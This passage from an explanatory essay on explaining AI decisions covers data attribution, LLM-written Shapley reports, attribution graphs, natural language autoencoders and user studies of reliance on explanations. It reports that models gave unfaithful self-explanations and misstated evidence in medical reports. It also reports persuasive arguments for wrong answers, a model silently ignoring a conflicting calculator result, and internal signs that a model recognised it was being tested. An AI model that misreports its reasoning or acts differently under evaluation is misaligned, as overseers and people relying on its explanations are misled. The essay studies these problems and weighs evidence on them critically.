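The comparison favors text search, because the researchers chose the best of the eleven methods separately for each model and form of question. The trained model still did better in 41 of 45 combinations. But almost half the time, its top ten included no correct source, even though it searched only a few thousand articles and their variants. A large language model's training data is vastly bigger. Another of the researchers' methods compared the model's internal activity with each document and combined the result with text similarity. It averaged 42.3%, only 2.0 points above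 the better of its two components.

DataDignity tests whether methods can find documents that support a model's answer. The models had also trained on paraphrases of the articles, so removing one article might not have changed the answer. The researchers did not retrain any model to check. They warn that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused the answer, and they recommend using the method to give a human auditor a short list of documents to inspect.

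### What attribution is for

The difference between support and cause matters more to some groups than to others. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution broadly, as acknowledging that a model used a work in some way to produce an output. It considers five groups: creators, publishers, platforms such as Reddit, AI companies, and readers or users.

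These groups want different things. A writer who wants payment might accept a licence that covers a whole collection, which requires no tracing of individual outputs. A writer who wants a reputation as an expert needs her name next to the particular claim. A reader may only want a reliable page to check a fact against. Some people want incompatible things, such as writers who want payment for their own work but use AI-generated art that draws on other people's. Some statements, such as "grass is green", need no source. Text matching may find the source of some facts but not of a writing style.

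Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single method can serve everyone and propose that the groups involved negotiate what attribution should achieve in each use. They also note that attribution requires openness about training data, which commercial services currently do not provide.

The rejected engineer does not fit well into any of the five groups. She didn't write the training data, and she isn't using the model. Acknowledging that her rejection drew on a recruitment website wouldn't help her much, because she wants to know what caused the rejection.

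### Turning scores into prose

Few applicants could make much sense of a table of Shapley values, so a company might ask a language model to turn the table into a letter. Suppose the letter reads, "Your limited experience was a main reason for our decision. Without that line in your résumé, your chance of rejection would have been 52%." The first sentence fairly summarizes the scores, but the second is wrong because the language model simply subtracted the Shapley value of 36 from 88. The real figure was 76%, because the university phrase was nearly enough for a rejection on its own.

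*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured errors of this kind in medicine. A prediction model estimated whether a person with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It used six kinds of information: demographics, cognitive tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein linked to the disease), spinal fluid and a gene. A program calculated a Shapley value for each kind, and a language model turned the values into a report for a doctor.

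Many patients never have the four more expensive tests, so Kamalov took 307 people who had taken all four and hid those results in every possible combination. He could then restore a hidden result and see whether the prediction changed.

The scores were misleading before a language model saw them. When a test is missing, the prediction model still needs something in its place, such as the average result, and this placeholder gets a Shapley value too. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures it as a share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs:

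phantom share = scores of missing tests / scores of all six kinds of information

Across five ways of handling missing tests, the share averaged 12 to 23%, and it rose to between 28 and 45% when all four tests were missing. Kamalov argues that a faithful attribution would give a missing test no credit. But the placeholder for a missing test may have changed the prediction. If it did, the score is faithful to the model, and the mistake is labeling that score "PET scan" when no scan was done.

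The result also depends on the comparison used. When Kamalov filled gaps with average values and measured scores against an average patient, the phantom share was exactly zero, because the placeholder and the comparison were identical. It was 17.8% when he measured scores against a sample of real patients.

Kamalov had four language models write 51,200 reports, using four kinds of prompt. Three of the models were open Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the prompt did not point out that tests were missing, the Qwen models mentioned it only 48% of the time. They sometimes cited a missing test as evidence. In a sample checked by another language model, 17.5% of their reports contained an error of this kind.

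Naming the missing tests in the prompt helped a great deal. The Qwen models then mentioned the gap 88% of the time, and at most 0.6% of the sampled reports used a missing test as evidence, though one report still treated four missing tests as reassuring negative findings. Across all the prompts, these models also reported a completed test as missing in 3.0% of reports on patients who had had every test. This never happened when the report had a fixed field for missing tests, in which the model could write "none".

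The Qwen models also misstated whether something raised or lowered the risk. About 12 to 14% of their claims about this contradicted the scores, whichever prompt Kamalov used. With a fixed template, the error rate was 26% for the smallest Qwen model and 8% for the largest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made only two such errors in 4,228 claims. These results call for some caution because other Claude models counted the errors, although they agreed well with a small set of annotations that a doctor had reviewed.

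An automatic checker sent faulty reports back for revision, but it missed most of these reversals. The share of Qwen reports with at least one reversal fell from 57% to 42%, mainly because the revised reports were shorter and made fewer claims.

The most useful sentence in such a report may be about whether a missing test is worth doing, but the scores do not contain this causal information. Kamalov counted a test as mattering if restoring its result moved the prediction by at least 10 percentage points. With the fixed template, 41% of the Qwen models' statements about whether a test mattered were correct, compared with 82% of Claude's. Neither figure is impressive, because across all the prompts, always writing "this test would not change the prediction" would have been right about 74% of the time in the cases the Qwen models wrote about and 83% of the time in Claude's.

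With the checker, accuracy rose to 69% for the Qwen models and 99.9% for Claude. But the checker worked by looking up the hidden test result and running the prediction again. A doctor could not do this for a real patient, because the test has not been done. The engineer's employer could do something similar by changing "one year" to "three years" in her résumé, running the model again and correcting the letter before sending it.

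## Explanations read from the network's internal activity

The company could also build an explanation from the numbers the network computes while processing the engineer's résumé. Such an explanation would not depend on what the model writes about itself, but researchers first have to translate the numbers into something people can read, and the translation may be wrong.

### Attribution graphs

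In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps from one prompt to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the technique, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The method has five steps:

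1. Replace the neurons. A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and artificial neurons process the information at each token. One neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute made of "features", which often respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, but only a small number are active at any token.
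2. Correct the substitute for this prompt. The features reproduce the neurons' work imperfectly, so the researchers add the missing amounts as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. Calculate which features drive which. A feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If "Texas" had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards "say Austin", it would contribute 2 (these numbers are invented).
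4. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output, then group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model continued with something that was not a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

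The last result is good evidence for the two-step account, because a model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would probably not have named Sacramento. The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two steps explain only part of the answer. Some of the other checks are weaker, because the researchers' way of suppressing features guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. They therefore give most weight to changes in the final output.

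A graph of the engineer's rejection might show a path to "reject" from her one year of experience or from the women's chess team. The company could then suppress the features for either one without rewriting her résumé. This would avoid unnatural sentences but could put the network into an unnatural state. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

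### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also compared an internal trace with the model's own explanation. They asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it correctly justifies 95, but it differs from the method in the graph. The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and separately learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions.

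This would be hard to discover from the model's answers, because both methods give the right result. The explanation would do well on a simulatability test and still be unfaithful.

### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A company that used this method to explain one job applicant's rejection would have a good chance of learning nothing useful. That case might be harder than average, because a résumé is much longer than a one-sentence prompt and graphs grow quickly with prompt length.

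There are gaps at each stage. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of features and other nodes in a graph by a factor of 10, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the diagrams in the papers are simplified further by hand.

The substitute model also reproduces the original's outputs imperfectly. For a small 18-layer model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded the easiest tokens and those the original got wrong. The corrections in step 2 make the outputs match exactly, but they would do so even if the two models worked differently, so only experiments on the original model can show whether they work in the same way.

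A graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another but not why, which is perhaps its most serious omission for the engineer. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph, but they suspect it helped direct the model's attention to the other words, which the method cannot detect. An applicant's name could similarly affect which parts of her résumé the model attends to. The graph might then show a path from her short experience to the rejection and leave out her name.

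### Translating activations into English

An expert has to interpret a separate graph for each prompt. Natural language autoencoders replace the graph with a paragraph of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built them for its Claude models.

An autoencoder compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it from the compressed version, which here is English text. The researchers make two modified copies of the model being studied. They record the original model's activations at one layer and one token, and feed them into the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a description. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces an estimate of the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer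 when the estimate is close.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The Claude autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

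This goal does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To keep the descriptions in fluent English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalised the verbalizer for straying far from that style.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers didn't have to think of asking about Russian first, which is an advantage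 over tests that can only measure an influence the researcher has chosen to vary.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that earlier result. An attribution graph supported this, because features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for a number ending in 92.

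The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. False claims like this remained common throughout training. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other methods.

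One such check is to edit a description. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions at the line break suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. This shows that the description had some connection to what the model did next, but not how much of the rest of the description was true.

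### Whether a good reconstruction is a good explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction test checks the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without correctly saying what the activation does. They compare this to a police line-up, in which a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him but still be wrong about what he did that night.

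Their main example is a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

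In the engineer's case, one description might read "a female applicant, whose sex counts against her" and another "a female applicant, whose sex makes no difference". Both identify an activation that represents a woman, so both could score well. The engineer cares about whether the applicant's sex counts against her, but the test checks that part of the description least.

Some of the evidence fits this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject rather than truth. However, all the claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment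 did not test claims about what the model was doing with that text.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on the activations, were better at sorting the same activations into categories, so a description can apparently be distinctive without being especially informative.

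Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to what a description claims an activation does, since they admit elsewhere that such claims can affect the reconstruction. If the activations already represent a coming rejection, for example, a description that leaves it out may score worse. But the score still could not show that the applicant's sex caused the rejection, because that depends on what happens in later layers, which are not part of the reconstructor's input.

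*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence for the method. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of people writing essays in English. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had represented but did not report well when asked.

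A description of a hiring model's internal activity might show that the model had inferred an applicant's native language from her cover letter, even if its output never mentioned the language. But a model can represent a fact without using it, so this would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove discrimination.

Some descriptions are harder to assess because there is nothing to check them against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 took a prompt to be a test of its behaviour. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never wrote that it might be in a test. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the signs usually became less common. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only registered the format of a test would behave the same way.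 The experiments support the claim that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and marking the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. The company could test the hypothesis with the editing method from the couplet, by changing "female" to "male" in a description, adding the resulting difference to the model's activations and checking whether the verdict changed. For an influence as obvious as sex, though, changing the résumé would be simpler.

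### Which internal states a model can report

These methods can also show why self-explanations miss some causes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a Claude model's activity that the model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in which a small push to the activations makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later. They averaged each direction over a thousand texts so that it would reflect the model's general tendency to use the token rather than the token's role in one passage. The J-space is their name for the part of the activity that a small set of these directions can account for.

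The J-space typically holds about 25 active directions at a time and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but the model's reports depend heavily on it. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the part of the pattern inside the J-space, which was about 6 to 7% of it, and in 5% of trials when they changed only the rest with equal strength.

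Some reasoning also depends on the J-space. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. If a résumé decision requires several steps like this, the model may be able to report some of them.

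Other processing uses the same information without going through the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The language it reported didn't match the language it wrote in because the two tasks drew on different parts of the network.

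Asking a model a question can also change what information it can report. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. A correct answer to a later question is therefore weak evidence that the information was in reportable form when the model made its decision.

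An applicant's name might affect a model's verdict on her résumé in the way that Spanish affected the continuation. The model could then identify her as a woman if asked, yet be unable to report the name's effect on its decision. Gurnee and colleagues did not test résumé screening, but when they suppressed much of the J-space, the model still classified the sentiment of a text almost as well as before, while its performance on multi-step questions collapsed. If a quick yes-or-no verdict on a résumé is more like sentiment classification than like answering a multi-step question, the reasons the model gives when asked may leave out much of what influenced the verdict.

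The model may have been able to report an idea even if the word for it is absent from the J-space. The basic method covers only ideas that fit in a single token, and the researchers describe it as an approximation. It also worked poorly for small numbers, which would be a problem in a case that depended on the difference between one and three years of experience.

### Who can look inside

All of these methods require access to a model's parameters and activations, which the developers of most leading commercial models keep private. If the company screens applicants through a service such as Claude or ChatGPT, it cannot trace the engineer's rejection without the developer's help. To do so on its own, it would need to screen applicants with a model whose parameters are public.

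Some of the tools for public models already exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained autoencoders. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model works almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. A company that had adapted an open model for hiring might therefore not have to train its own autoencoder. *J-Space*, a tutorial on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of Gurnee and colleagues' method on an open model.

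The method still takes considerable computation and human work. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of autoencoder training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The trained autoencoder produces about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. If the engineer's résumé, the job description and the instructions came to 2,000 tokens, describing the activations for all of them at just one layer would take about a million tokens. Someone would then have to find the few claims that might explain her rejection and test them on the model.

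## How explanations change what readers believe and do

Few recruiters will ever examine how a model computed its decision. The recruiter who screened the engineer saw "reject" with a one-sentence explanation and had to decide whether to follow the recommendation. A useful explanation makes recruiters follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

Reliance means acting on a model's output. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale. Sun cites the common definition of over-reliance, which is accepting an incorrect output or leaving a decision to a model that should not make it. A doctor over-relies on a model if she accepts its wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), language models make reliance harder to measure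 because their outputs are complex and conversational. For example, a recruiter might accept a model's verdict on a candidate but reject the reason it gives.

Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Informative explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 | 59 | 63 |
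| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 | 21 | 6 |
| All recommendations accepted | 68 | 80 | 69 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 68 | 87 |

A decision is correct when the recruiter accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. The persuasive explanations raise acceptance from 68 to 80 but make decisions worse. The informative explanations improve decisions but hardly change total acceptance, so a survey of average trust might not detect the improvement.

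### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

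| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants were still slightly more accurate with explanations, because agreement rose more for right answers. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction. The accuracy figures are low because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

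The best format depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, sources alone would work best only until accuracy reached about 57%. Above that, sources with an explanation would do better, because there would be fewer wrong answers to catch.

Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65% wanted to ask one after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after seeing the answer with an explanation.

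Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave the answer "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of South America's 430 million. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not introduce the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

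Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not. Those who opened one may also have been more careful to begin with.

These explanations were all justifications, because the researchers asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. But readers often take a justification for an account of what the model did. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers. Some thought so because the responses went step by step, others because they cited sources. A few participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT describes "how a normal person would reach the answer".

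### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They told models to argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. Online workers rated how convincing that answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. GPT-4's arguments raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's and GPT-3.5's raised it by 0.1 or less.

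The comparison between the three models is unreliable. Ratings given before anyone had read an argument should have been similar, but they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a wider spread than the largest effect. The workers gave GPT-4's arguments 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, but when another GPT-4 model checked 100 of them for persuasive techniques, it found selective evidence in 79. A model can apparently argue for a wrong answer without saying much that is false, by choosing which true things to mention.

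Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, also used common-sense questions, on which ordinary people are as good as experts. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Raters saw each answer with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. Ratings of answers shown without arguments came from an earlier study.

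An argument in favour raised the rating of wrong answers by about 0.46 points. It also lowered the rating of right answers, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. The researchers suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers suspect that it is only plausible. Without arguments, right answers scored 1.85 points higher than wrong ones on average. With an argument in favour, the gap shrank to 1.04, so people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

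In both experiments, the researchers asked for one-sided arguments. A model explaining its own mistake may argue less skilfully, or it may produce similarly one-sided arguments without being asked.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers each, 10 right and 30 wrong. Every answer came with an explanation by a Llama model. After each rating, people said what they had based it on, which was the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When people relied on what they already knew, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

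This does not prove that explanations caused the misplaced trust, because nobody saw an answer without one. People who noticed an error may also have credited their own knowledge, so the first group would consist mostly of people who were persuaded. But the results by difficulty, which do not depend on people's stated reasons, suggest the same thing. On easy questions, trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. The two most persuasive styles for wrong answers combined a neutral tone with citations or statistics, which is also how a careful expert writes.

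### Showing both sides

If one-sided arguments mislead people, having a model also present the case against its answer may not solve the problem. When people in Palta and colleagues' study read both arguments, they rated wrong answers about the same as they did with no arguments, but rated right answers about 0.7 points lower. The gap between right and wrong answers was 1.22 points, still well below the 1.85 without arguments.

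Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) are more optimistic in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, in one of five formats, with 25 people per format.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
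|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's table does not support its abstract's claims that reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time, the same as for people who saw both sides. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7 points, and the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

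Participants also said whether each text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments (83.0%), compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 had produced both the answers and the full reasoning, while a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards and had no part in producing the answers.

Readers who see a model's full reasoning may not notice its flaws. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning that contained errors and found that those who missed an error kept trusting the model. Higher trust was associated with finding fewer errors.

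### Doctors

Expertise only partly protects against over-reliance on AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment shows that experts over-rely on AI but not how explanations would affect that reliance.

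The best evidence that explanations help also comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave a second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third group a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and a fourth group a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

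Doctors followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31% of the time when they didn't, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors catch the model's errors. Doctors followed right diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, and the model's diagnoses were also better, with 80% correct compared with 75%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where the quality of the advice was the same in every format, though they point out that this excludes cases where the advice could make the most difference. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of doctors, so the doctors could have improved simply by deferring to it more.

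The list of five diagnoses did worst of the three formats. Doctors followed its first suggestion 63 to 80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong. The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. Listing alternatives evidently doesn't have the same effect as giving doctors reasons to doubt the first suggestion.

Two other studies add to this mixed evidence. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased responses greatly reduced the benefit, and more reasoning from the model did not restore it. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These averages do not show what happened when the model was wrong.

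### Two ways to mislead a recruiter

Most of these experiments varied whether the answer was right, not whether the explanation was faithful. They therefore measure the harm from convincing arguments for wrong answers, but not the different harm from unfaithful explanations of right answers.

Suppose a model advises a recruiter to reject an applicant who lacks a compulsory licence. The model bases this advice on the applicant's college, but its explanation cites the missing licence. A recruiter who follows the advice makes the right decision. The harm comes later, if the recruiter assumes that the model checks licences and so stops checking them, or if the model advises rejecting a licensed graduate of the same college.

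Suppose the model rejects a good programmer because she has worked only at small firms. Its explanation gives that reason and adds that people from small firms struggle with large projects. The explanation is faithful, but it may persuade the recruiter to make a bad decision because the reason itself is bad. Faithfulness helps only if the reader can recognise a bad reason. For example, if the explanation said that she had four months of experience, a recruiter who saw four years on her résumé would spot the mistake.

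As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, only tests of the model can reveal an unfaithful explanation. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. To find a bad argument, a recruiter has to check its claims against the résumé and other evidence, and no test of the model can replace that check.

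### Explanations as arguments to assess

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Developers could even restrict the model to giving arguments without a verdict. Researchers would then measure whether people made better decisions, including how often they harmfully overrode the model. The persuasive explanations in the recruiter's table would do poorly on this test, even though they would score well on a trust rating.

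Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Taken literally, this conflicts with treating explanations as arguments, because the quality of an argument does not depend on what caused the model's verdict. If the model's explanation is that an applicant lacks a required licence, the recruiter can check the résumé and the rule and safely reject him for that reason, even if his college caused the model's verdict. Since Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful, requiring faithfulness would also rule out much of what they recommend.

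The two claims are compatible if the condition covers only actions that depend on how the model works. A developer fixing a fault, an auditor looking for discrimination and a recruiter deciding whether to trust the next verdict all need the real cause of an output. Herrewijnen and colleagues list debugging and auditing among the uses of self-explanations, and their condition should apply in full to both. It should also apply to advice about what a rejected applicant could change.

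For everyone else, the proposal depends on readers being able and willing to assess an argument. Participants in Fan and colleagues' study were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they relied on their own knowledge than when they relied on the explanation. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source.

Even a diligent recruiter can check only the reasons a model gives. In Karvonen and Marks's study, two applicants, Williams and Baker, had the same résumé, but the model gave one reason to accept the woman and a different reason to reject the man. A recruiter could confirm that both reasons were sound, follow both recommendations and still treat two equal applicants differently. To prevent this, the recruiter would have to apply the same reasons to every applicant, including those the model raised against only one of them.

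## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

The recruiter can check an explanation against the résumé or ignore it, but the rejected engineer has to rely on whatever the company sends her. What the company must send depends on where she lives and what kind of decision it made. Bias-audit laws such as New York's don't entitle her to any information about her own case, while data protection law in the European Union may entitle her to considerably more.

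### The €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Its preamble gives the example of online recruitment without human involvement. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued that this phrase does not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have that right under the phrase.

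The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But according to the information it sent her, her credit was very good, which supported giving her the contract.

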